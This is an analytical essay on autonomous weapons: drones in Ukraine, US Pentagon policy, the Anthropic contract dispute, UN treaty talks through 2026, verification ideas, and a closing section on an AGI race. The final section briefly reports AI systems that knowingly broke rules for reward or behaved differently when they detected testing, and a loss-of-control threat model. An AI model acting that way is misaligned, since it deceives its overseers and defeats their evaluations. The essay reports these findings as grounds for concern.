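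The drone had no antenna, so nobody could have steered it or approved its final dive. A person could still have chosen the target beforehand, since a cruise missile can also reach a preselected target without a radio link. The Ukrainian investigators think people sent the drone to the general area and software then picked out propane tanks, which it had learned to recognise, but they describe the tanks only as the most likely target. Ukraine has an interest in publicising Russian misconduct, although the missing antennas are hard to explain any other way.

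Ukrainian intelligence had earlier described another Russian drone, the V2U, which navigates by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain. Recovered V2Us had no communications equipment either, but such drones are still a small share of those in use, according to McAuliffe's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026). Before the July strike, The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reported that CSIS had found no weapons in Ukraine that could find, select and attack targets entirely on their own.

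Terminal guidance is much more common. VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes an attack near the border village of Borysivka, where Russian jamming had already brought down two ordinary drones. A Ukrainian crew then sent a Bumblebee, a drone that can finish an attack by itself. The navigator confirmed the target, a building, and the pilot locked on to it. The drone lost its link on the way down but still hit the building. A person chose the target, but nobody could have called off the attack in its last seconds.

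There is less evidence from elsewhere. Both sides in Sudan's war have attacked towns and bases with drones, but no widely reported investigation has shown that software chose the targets. A drone that flies to coordinates entered before launch, as the basic Iranian Shahed drones used across the Middle East do, is not autonomous in this sense. The American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed an estimated 120 children and led to a Pentagon investigation, but no public evidence shows that a weapon selected the school by itself.

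### Why armed forces want more autonomy

Jamming is the most pressing reason to use autonomous weapons in Ukraine. CSIS found that terminal guidance raised the hit rate of small attack drones from 10–20% to 70–80%. One or two drones can then achieve what would otherwise take eight or nine. If a drone costs $500, eight cost $4,000, while two fitted with a $100 guidance module each cost $1,200.

But jamming explains the use of terminal guidance better than the use of full autonomy. A pilot who can see the target before the link fails can still choose it. Both armies also fly drones controlled through a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot disrupt. Jamming is therefore a reason to let software select targets mainly when a drone has to fly beyond the reach of any reliable link.

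Speed matters most in defence. A missile travelling at 900 metres per second covers its last 25 kilometres in under half a minute, and a crew facing several at once may not have time to approve each shot. This is why navies accepted automatic guns decades ago. Attacking a parked truck seldom requires such speed. Even so, a US targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 says that the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

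Large numbers of drones also create a staffing problem. Ukraine made about two million drones in 2024, and each piloted drone needs at least one trained person while it is in the air. Software that flies the drones would remove most of that burden, and a person could still approve each strike. An officer who spent 20 seconds on each decision could approve 180 strikes an hour, though that may be too little time to review them carefully. The case for dropping human approval is strongest when drones are numerous, fast and cut off from their operators all at once.

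Even a government that would rather keep people in charge fears falling behind. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's deputy prime minister, said that Ukraine had to deploy AI drones quickly and widely to avoid losing a technological race with Russia. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) justifies faster adoption by saying that competitors use autonomous technologies with little regard for human oversight. Both arguments rely on the pessimists' premise about rivals, though Russia is already using its weapons in Ukraine.

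### Programmes and money

The United States is reorganising its forces around autonomous weapons. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The Pentagon wants it to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The army has orders to speed up fielding autonomous fires (weapons such as artillery and missiles) by fiscal year 2028, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

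The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026, including unarmed and remotely piloted vehicles. For fiscal 2027, the administration wants $1.5 trillion for national defence as a whole. A stopgap law bars most new programmes from starting before 11 December 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

The new command may also struggle to win support in Congress, as the title of Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests. But a Senate bill would create a similar command, so the dispute is not only about whether to build the weapons.

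China publishes no figure for autonomous weapons. It showed pilotless combat aircraft, ground vehicles and submarines at a parade in Beijing in September 2025, but a parade cannot show how much they can do without a human operator. President Putin said that Russia made more than 1.5 million drones in 2024, but did not say how many had AI guidance. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025 for more than $2.6 billion. In 2024, its forces bought their first 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of that year's production.

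These totals are a poor guide to how close an army is to having autonomous weapons. A drone that can recognise a tank and follow it to the point of impact already has most of the necessary parts. Letting it choose which tank to attack mostly requires changing its software. An army with many such drones is somewhat like a state with nuclear latency, except that it could complete its weapons in far less time.

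### The Pentagon's own rules

The main American limit is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might do so by choosing the area, the time and the type of target, then launching a weapon that finds the targets itself. The directive doesn't require a person to approve each strike, although people sometimes describe it as requiring a "human in the loop".

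The directive's other requirements are more specific.

- Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before forces receive it.
- Testing must give enough confidence that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy who is trying to defeat it.
- The weapon must keep to the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions.
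- Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks can skip the senior review if an operator supervises them and they attack objects, not people.

It is hard to know whether the review has ever stopped a weapon. The Pentagon said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed a review, according to Breaking Defense. In 2023 it refused to discuss the process for any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop. The Arms Control Association read the 2023 version of the policy as an attempt to make autonomous weapons easier to field by clarifying the steps. The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* now requires the Pentagon to report waivers.

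The rules may also loosen soon. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. His memorandum calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but also for reliable, controllable systems. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the existing directive has no specific testing procedures for AI, so an update could also make it stricter.

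O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the Senate's defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority. The Senate had not passed the bill by mid-November.

The Pentagon says its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The Phalanx can do both, so the statement is true only if the Phalanx's software does not count as AI.

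### Why commanders may want limits

Officers have their own reason to be careful, because an unreliable weapon can kill people on their own side. In 2003 American Patriot batteries, which can fire automatically, shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq and killed three airmen. The system had misclassified both aircraft as missiles.

In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a hasty rewrite of the directive could lead to more friendly fire. He added that an enemy might trick an autonomous weapon into killing civilians in an allied country so that the ally would close its bases to American forces.

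This kind of restraint lasts only while the weapons are unreliable. It may also weaken in a desperate war, when commanders will accept more risk. Ukraine is a partial exception, because it is fighting for survival yet its rules still require a person to make the final decision to strike. Major Danylo Polozhukhno, who serves in a Ukrainian drone regiment, says his unit does not use drones that choose and attack targets by themselves. Kokhanovskyi, the developer who described the "Terminator" test, now works on interceptors against Shahed drones and would very much like to make them fully autonomous, but the rule applies to interceptors too.

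Other governments have adopted looser wording. Britain promises "context-appropriate human involvement", according to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*. China said in 2018 that it favoured banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. In November 2026 the US treasury secretary said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that rely on AI. He did not provide a written text, define which decisions were covered or say how compliance would be checked.

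### Can companies refuse?

Armed forces buy much of their AI from private companies, which can set their own terms. In 2026, during talks with the Pentagon over a $200 million contract, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, insisted that Claude not be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted Claude for all lawful purposes and said it could not let a private company dictate how it used its tools in an emergency, according to S&P Global.

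The talks failed. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which shut it out of government contracts, and Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, as Tom's Hardware reports. Anthropic sued. In March Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. In August she ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism, Fortune (2026) reports. The government was expected to appeal, and a separate case over another designation was still before a court in Washington, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

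The ruling protects a company from retaliation, but it does not oblige the Pentagon to accept the company's terms. The government has since tried to discourage companies from refusing its terms. Trump's June memorandum tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Hegseth had already ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

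Anthropic's objection was also conditional. Built In reports that the company said today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, so the objection might not apply to better models. People could also dispute what the refusal means, because there is no agreement on what an autonomous weapon is, as Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

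A military that is refused by one company can usually find another supplier. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon around the time Anthropic's talks collapsed. Google left a Pentagon project on analysing drone footage in 2018 after its employees protested, and other companies took over the work. In 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Even a refusal by every leading AI company would not have affected the drones in Zaporizhzhia, which ran on small computers that anyone can buy.

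### Limits on building or conditions of use?

Set side by side, the restraints leave governments free to build autonomous weapons.

| Restraint | What it limits | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | How the Pentagon develops, tests, fields and uses the weapons | The Pentagon or the president |
| Ukraine's rule on the final decision | Use | Ukraine's government |
| British policy | Use | Britain's government |
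| Anthropic's terms | What customers do with one company's models | The company, or a customer who changes supplier |

The American review comes closest to a limit on building autonomous weapons, because officials could refuse to let development begin. But it is a procedure for giving permission, and the department that runs it also wants the weapons.

Conditions of use still matter, because if Ukraine's rule holds, a person looks at a target before a drone attacks it. But an army can abandon such a rule faster than it can reverse a ban on building. If it already has the drones and the software, it could drop the rule in a day, and its enemy might not notice for weeks. If it has no autonomous weapons, it needs time to make them, as Finland found when it wanted mines again.

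### Are autonomous weapons decisive?

A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, describes cheap AI-driven systems as decisive in recent conflicts and attributes about 70% of Russian casualties to drones. Azerbaijan's 2020 victory over Armenian forces supports the idea that an early lead in drones can settle a war. In that 44-day war, Azerbaijan's Turkish and Israeli drones destroyed old air defences and then the tanks and guns behind them. Far larger numbers of drones that needed no pilots could do the same to a better-armed country that had prepared no defence.

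However, people controlled most of the drones in both wars, so the figures show the value of cheap, precise attack from the air, and only part of that value comes from autonomy. In Ukraine, both sides have had large numbers of drones for years, and neither has won. Each has copied the other's designs and found ways to jam, net or shoot down its drones. Hegseth said that Ukraine's lesson is "not that one type of drone wins wars" but the need to adapt quickly, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. He named the project to create the new command after Agincourt, where English longbows beat a larger French army in 1415, though Vincent points out that France went on to win the war.

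A weapon made largely from commercial parts is also hard to monopolise. The first hydrogen bomb gave the United States a three-year lead over a rival with enormous resources. Russia builds self-targeting drones with a computer it cannot legally import. A lead of a few months could win a battle or a short war against an unprepared enemy, but probably not a long rivalry between great powers.

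## Can a treaty limit autonomous weapons?

A government can drop its own limits on autonomous weapons at any time, but a treaty would make those limits part of a bargain with other governments. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), now 128 states, have been discussing the subject in Geneva since 2014. In November 2026 they agreed to work out an "instrument" by 2028, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

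### What the supporters want

The laws of war require commanders to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid excessive harm to civilians. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that both are much harder if commanders cannot predict what an autonomous weapon will hit. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the UN human rights office also worries that nobody might be accountable for a machine's mistake, and that armed groups and criminals might get hold of weapons that target people.

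The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer support a treaty but think campaigners have relied too heavily on the claim that machines cannot recognise civilians, an objection that better software might one day remove. In a 2019 article they put human dignity first, arguing that a machine that kills people reduces them to data. This argument could support a taboo because it would still apply if the weapons worked perfectly.

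Rosert and Sauer also warned in 2021 against copying the campaign to ban landmines, because autonomy is a function that many kinds of weapon can have, rather than a kind of object like a mine. They therefore favoured a duty to keep humans in control rather than a list of forbidden weapons.

Most supporters of a treaty now propose two tiers, prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. Cordula Droege of the ICRC says the aim is "not about banning all autonomous weapon systems", according to The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns*. The ICRC's 2021 proposal would treat some familiar weapons roughly as follows.

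| Weapon | Treatment under the ICRC's proposal |
|---|---|
| Ship defence gun that fires at incoming missiles | Legal, with human supervision |
| Loitering munition that attacks radars | Legal, with limits on where and for how long it searches |
| Drone that looks for trucks | Mostly illegal, because civilians use trucks too |
| Drone that looks for people | Illegal |
| Weapon that changes its own idea of a target in ways its users cannot predict | Illegal |

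Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, supports the same two prohibitions. Human Rights Watch (2022) would add a general duty to keep every other autonomous weapon under "meaningful human control". Supporters have never fully agreed on what that phrase requires. It could require a person to approve each strike, or only to choose the area, time and type of target.

### The case against a ban

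American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued in 2013 that a ban would fail. They expected autonomy to arrive in small steps, with no obvious point at which to forbid the next one. A weapon might first warn its operator, then suggest a target, then fire unless the operator objected. States that saw a military advantage would refuse to sign or would cheat, and the cheating would be hard to detect.

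Anderson and Waxman also thought a ban might lead to more deaths. Software does not panic or seek revenge, and it might eventually distinguish targets better than a frightened soldier does. They preferred to let standards develop gradually from the existing laws of war, starting with the legal reviews that armed forces carry out on new weapons.

The United States has taken a similar position. It told the Geneva talks in 2018 that autonomous functions could reduce harm to civilians, and in 2021 it proposed a voluntary code of conduct. Its delegation said a non-binding text would help clarify what the law requires and promote responsible behaviour, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. Russia went further at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting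 Parties to the Convention*. Its delegate saw no convincing case for any new restriction and wanted each state to decide for itself how to keep humans in control.

A weapon can be accurate without choosing its own target, which weakens the argument that autonomous weapons save lives. In Ukraine, terminal guidance has greatly raised the hit rate of drones while a pilot still picks what to attack. Requiring a person to choose the target would keep most of that benefit, but it would rule out drones that find their own targets beyond the reach of any radio link. The rule would also need an exception for defence against fast missiles, and the ICRC's proposal includes one.

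Governments also disagree about what existing law demands, which weakens the claim that it is enough. The United States and Turkey, for example, do not belong to the 1977 treaty that obliges its members to review new weapons. Austria's delegate warned at the September meeting that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law. A new treaty could set a common minimum, but a vague treaty would leave the same disagreements in place.

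Anderson and Waxman's prediction that powerful states would refuse to sign a treaty is much harder to rebut. Thirteen years later there is still no treaty, and the states with the most advanced weapons are among those resisting one.

### Can anyone check?

The same drone may need a person's approval for every strike or for none, depending on its software. A technician could remove the approval step hours after an inspector confirmed that it worked. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal fails if a state can finish the weapon between inspections, and this software change could take only minutes.

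The speed of a software change also helps a little, because a rival with similar drones could update its own software just as quickly. Neither side could expect a long monopoly, so cheating would bring less advantage than it would with a hydrogen bomb. But the threat of an equal response deters cheating only if the other side is likely to notice it.

CNAS suggests limiting the physical characteristics of AI-enabled weapons, which outsiders can see, instead of their software. States might cap the range or payload of small attack drones, or the number that one vehicle can launch. Satellites and captured weapons would provide some evidence of compliance. But these limits would also apply to drones flown by human pilots, which armies value highly. Requiring every drone to carry a radio antenna, which the one in Zaporizhzhia lacked, would restrict armies less but be nearly useless, because an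 army could install the antenna and not use it.

Inspectors could instead read the software. They would learn what the weapon recognises as a target and probably how to fool it, so states would face a severe trade-off between transparency and security. On 4 September 2026, Turkey's delegate stated for the record that nothing in the group's report should require states to share source code or training data, according to a United Nations transcript. Even a state that agreed to share its code could show inspectors one program and load a different one onto the weapon.

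Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who favour a ban, proposed a way to examine strikes afterwards. It works in four steps.

1. For each strike, the weapon's control system records what the operator saw and the command to attack.
2. A computer reduces the record to a hash, a short code that would change if anybody altered the record.
3. The army sends the hash to a treaty organisation straight away and keeps the record itself secret.
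4. If somebody later questions a strike, the army hands over that one record, and inspectors check it against the hash.

Such a system would reveal very little in normal times, and inspectors would check only a sample of records. If 5% of an army's strikes had no human approval, inspectors who examined 59 records at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one such strike (1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 0.95). If the share were 1%, they would need 299 records for the same chance.

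Those figures hold only if the records are honest. A hash proves that nobody has changed a record since the army sent the code, but the army could have faked the approval before then or left the strike out. A genuine record may also show only that an officer pressed a button after a few seconds. The method would be better at helping willing governments prove their good behaviour than at catching violators.

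The last remedy is to write rules about targets instead of technology. A ban on autonomous weapons that hunt people is simple enough for soldiers to remember, and a captured drone might contain evidence of a violation, such as software trained on pictures of people. Armies could still use automatic defences against missiles, which makes the rule easier for them to accept. But infantry are among the main targets in Ukraine, and a drone trained to find trucks will kill their drivers. An investigator would also have to show that the drone had selected the victim by itself.

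None of these methods would reliably expose a government determined to cheat, though together they would make routine violations harder to hide. A treaty might still hold, as the ban on blinding lasers has without inspectors. But armies want autonomous drones more than they wanted those lasers, so the failed rules for submarines may be a closer comparison.

### Seven years of talk and the failure of 2021

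The CCW's members held informal meetings of experts on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up a formal group of government experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Stop Killer Robots (2018) reported that by 2018 most states in the group wanted a binding treaty, but that the group could agree only to keep exploring options.

The CCW's members decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal. They still adopted a ban on blinding lasers, but consensus lets the states with the most to lose from a rule decide how strict it can be. Supporters of consensus reply that it keeps those states in the negotiations, as South Korea and India both argued in 2026.

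The members hold a review conference every five years, which can open negotiations on a new protocol. Supporters of a treaty hoped the December 2021 conference would do so. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) blames Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing it, and counts 40 countries that had called for new law by then. China was on the list only because it supported a ban on use.

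The conference told the experts to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022) and gave them ten days of meetings in 2022 to do so. The ICRC (2021) called the outcome a missed opportunity, though it thought a majority of states were now ready to give up weapons that posed unacceptable risks.

### Votes in New York

Frustrated governments turned to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution over any country's objection. In December 2024 the Assembly voted by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold a meeting on the subject. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) names Belarus, North Korea and Russia as the three opponents. Officials from 96 countries came to the meeting in New York in May 2025.

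That autumn, 156 states backed a further resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee, and five opposed it. The United States voted against it after supporting the 2024 resolution. According to Stop Killer Robots (2025), states used the text to ask the CCW's members to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiation". In October 2026, 163 states in the same committee supported a call to negotiate an instrument.

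These votes show that the idea is popular, but they are not binding, and voting for a resolution is a much smaller commitment than joining a treaty. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument, but only about 70 that were ready to start negotiating from the draft then under discussion.

### The text of September 2026

The experts had received a clearer task in 2023: to agree on the elements of an instrument without deciding its legal status. Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired 30 days of formal meetings over three years and revised a draft as the talks went on. In United Nations (2025), a group of governments called that draft a sufficient basis for completing the task. Progress elsewhere in the CCW was slow, and the members' annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol.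 13, No. 5*.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September 2026, after the chair had proposed stopping the clock so that the 4 September deadline would not pass.

The negotiators' most useful achievement was to describe the weapons they were discussing. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft from the previous December, already described a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. On 4 September the chair explained how to interpret the final wording.

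- A system falls within the description if it is capable of doing these things, whatever its designers intended it for.
- It still counts if people choose only a category of target, such as tanks, and the system decides which tanks to attack.
- It does not count merely because it attacks a specific group that people have picked out themselves, such as a particular enemy formation.

A treaty that defines autonomous weapons by what they can do would be easier to verify than one that relies on how an army says it uses them. Under such a definition, a drone that can select targets counts as autonomous even when its crew approves each strike. But the definition would also cover automatic defences that have been in service for decades, so a treaty could not sensibly ban every weapon that meets it.

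The report also affirms that the laws of war apply, calls for human judgement and control, and lists measures to reduce risk and keep people accountable. Turkey accepted this on the understanding that control did not mean constant direct control and that the report created no new obligations.

Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) says that Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on weakening widely supported passages, and negotiators accepted the changes to reach consensus. The final version has no references to design and development, ethics, predictability or reliability. Without design and development, the elements cover the building of the weapons less fully than their use. Negotiators also removed traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a weapon came to attack something, which any system for examining strikes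 would need.

Governments disagreed about whether the two tiers had survived. France and Spain said they had, while Cuba regretted their loss. The remaining prohibitions cover systems that cannot comply with the laws of war, which armies are already forbidden to use. There is no ban on weapons that target people, a subject the experts had not taken up.

### What happened in November

A week after adopting the report, governments set out what they wanted from the November review conference. The positions in the table come from the United Nations transcripts of the two September meetings.

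| Government | What it wanted |
|---|---|
| Austria, Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand | Negotiations, leading to binding rules |
| France | Negotiations if others would accept them, otherwise more work by the experts |
| China | A mandate acceptable to everyone, reached by consensus |
| India | More time to deliberate, and no stigma on the technology |
| United States | Several more years on how existing law applies, with voluntary exchanges about national practice |
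| Russia | More discussion and no new restrictions |
| Turkey | No step towards a binding treaty |

Panama suggested that without negotiations, the experts should meet for at most five days a year, since they would only repeat themselves.

The conference opened on 16 November. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots wanted it to allow one year for negotiating a protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

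UN talks on autonomous weapons have not produced a binding agreement. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and Israel did the most to block consensus, mainly because they did not want the result to be binding. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* names the same three countries. Advocacy groups quoted by the Associated Press, in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, put most of the blame on Russia.

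On 21 November 2026, the conference's members agreed to "elaborate" an international instrument on autonomous weapons over the next two years. They chose that word because some countries would not accept "negotiate", the conference's president, Julien Thöni, told reporters (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). The experts will continue their work in 2027 and 2028, concentrating on how the laws of war apply to these weapons. In 2028 they are to recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol.

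The experts' task has changed from elaborating "possible measures", under the 2021 decision, to elaborating an instrument. This is real but small progress, because a state that opposes a binding treaty can refuse its consent again in 2028.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and said that the way to a binding treaty was "still open". She also acknowledged to Anews that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a treaty finished by the end of 2026. Procedural disputes had kept the review conference from its intended purpose of reviewing how members were carrying out the CCW's existing rules.

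### A treaty without the military powers

Supporters have two ways around the veto, one of which is in the CCW itself. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) points to Article 8, under which any member can propose a new protocol in writing. If a majority of the 128 members (at least 65) agrees, the UN secretary-general must call a conference to negotiate it. By September, 70 members had said they were ready for negotiations, which would be enough if they all backed the proposal. However, Article 8 also requires the conference to adopt a protocol in the same manner as the original Convention, which governments agreed by consensus in 1980. Objectors could argue that this still lets them veto the protocol's adoption.

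The other way is to negotiate outside the CCW, as the supporters of the landmine treaty did. A group of willing states or the General Assembly could start negotiations, set a deadline and adopt a text by vote. Human Rights Watch has recommended this since the failure of 2021, arguing that the CCW's members have no common purpose and no deadlines.

Singapore's delegate raised the main objection at the September meeting, saying that a treaty could hardly be effective if the states with significant capabilities stayed out. Russia, the United States and Israel would almost certainly stay out. Ukraine and Russia's other neighbours would have strong reasons to stay out too, judging by what has happened to the landmine ban. South Africa wants a binding treaty but warned against moving the talks elsewhere, because rival forums could deepen the divisions.

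A treaty of this kind could still affect countries outside it. The landmine treaty closed so much of the market that Finland now struggles to buy mines. The supply of autonomous drones would be much harder to restrict, because their makers can use ordinary commercial cameras and computers. Pressure through alliances is more promising. If several NATO members joined, their forces might be unable to take part in American operations that relied on the banned weapons, which would give the United States some reason to adapt. But those members might equally interpret the treaty loosely to protect the alliance.

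Stigma would also be weaker because violations would be harder to prove. A laboratory can show that a victim was exposed to sarin, but a government accused of using a banned drone could say that a pilot had chosen the target. A treaty without the military powers would therefore have the most effect on countries that were unlikely to use the weapons anyway. It would give the military powers a standard to measure themselves against if they later changed their minds, but it might reduce the pressure on them in the Geneva talks.

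### What the United States and China agreed

The United States and China could also limit military AI between themselves, which would need the consent of two governments instead of 128. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. They gave up little by doing so, since neither had shown any wish to hand that decision to a computer.

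The talks in autumn 2026 covered more topics but produced less in writing. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, Axios reported. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", according to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke.

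Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, went further and claimed that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. China's phrase is compatible with Bessent's claim, but it is a general principle about AI and does not mention weapons.

Even if it were put in writing, the pledge Bessent described would restrict very little. A commander who sends a hundred self-targeting drones into an area has been involved in a military decision, so both countries could keep every weapon they have and truthfully say they were complying.

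The incident channel requires less trust. If an autonomous weapon attacks a ship by mistake in the South China Sea, the other side will have to judge quickly whether somebody ordered the attack. A channel could carry an assurance within minutes, like the one the German commander accepted at Anzio, and nobody would have to inspect the software first.

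## Does the record apply to far more capable AI?

Anyone can buy the parts for drones that choose their own targets, so no state is likely to keep a long lead in them. But some writers on strategy think the first state to have artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence could overpower the rest, so no state will hold back from building it. AGI would do most mental work at least as well as the most capable people, and superintelligence would far surpass them.

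### The decisive-advantage claim

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes several versions of the claim. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. President Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wants the industry to slow down, but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might get there first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi takes this to mean a pause that China did not join.

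The claim that a short lead would grow by itself goes further than the pessimists' general argument. AI already helps companies build its successors, so the leader's systems might improve faster and faster while the rival fell behind. The leader might then find the rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence, and no longer have to fear retaliation.

Like Patell and Guest, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that such an advantage is possible. He thinks countermeasures could defeat these methods even if a superintelligence devised them. Spies might also steal the leader's systems before the lead mattered.

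Governments do not consistently act as if they were in a race to superintelligence that only one side can win. The United States has let the chipmaker Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd in such a race. Rendall and colleagues also find little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence, though they think American talk of a race could push it to start.

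### Is the race worth winning?

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race. The United States might lose it, or a frightened rival might start a war to stop it. The third danger, which is new, is that the winner might be unable to control what it had built. The winner would then have gained nothing, because the system would pursue its own goals at everyone's expense. As grounds for concern, they cite AI systems that knowingly broke rules to get a reward, and others that behaved differently when they could tell they were being tested.

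Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the same danger was a reason to race. He wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", since the leader could use part of its lead to make the system safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes China would not attack first and that an American government would slow down once ahead.

The danger of losing control of an AI system weakens a state's motive to race, but how much depends on what its rival does. Suppose a state assigns a value of 10 to winning with a system it controls, 5 to a world in which neither side builds one, 2 to living under a system its rival controls, and 0 to a loss of control. Suppose also that each side has an even chance of winning a race, and that the risk of losing control is the same whoever builds the system.

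| Risk of losing control | Build alone | Both race | Only the rival builds | Neither builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 5.4 | 1.8 | 5 |
| 30% | 7 | 4.2 | 1.4 | 5 |
| 60% | 4 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 5 |

At a 10% risk of catastrophe, both sides would rather race than hold back together. At 30%, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, so both race although both would prefer that neither did. At 60%, a state would hold back if it trusted its rival to do the same. It would still race if it expected the rival to go ahead, because the risk would be the same either way and it might at least win.

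The reply is therefore right about a state whose rival is also holding back, but it gives a state little reason to drop out of a race alone. Racing might raise the risk by leaving less time for safety work. But if the rival's project carried a 30% risk with no competitor, a race would have to raise the risk to about 77% before staying out was the better choice.

These numbers also depend on leaders believing the risk. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control rather than fall behind.

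### AI and nuclear technology compared

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Far more capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Governments, in secret | Private companies that sell to the public |
| Commercial value | Power stations came after the bomb | Large before any decisive military use |
| Pace | Three or four years between American and Soviet tests | Leads of perhaps four to eight months |
| Payoff | Measurable from the first explosion | Unknown in advance |
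| Scarce input | Fissile material | Advanced chips in large numbers |

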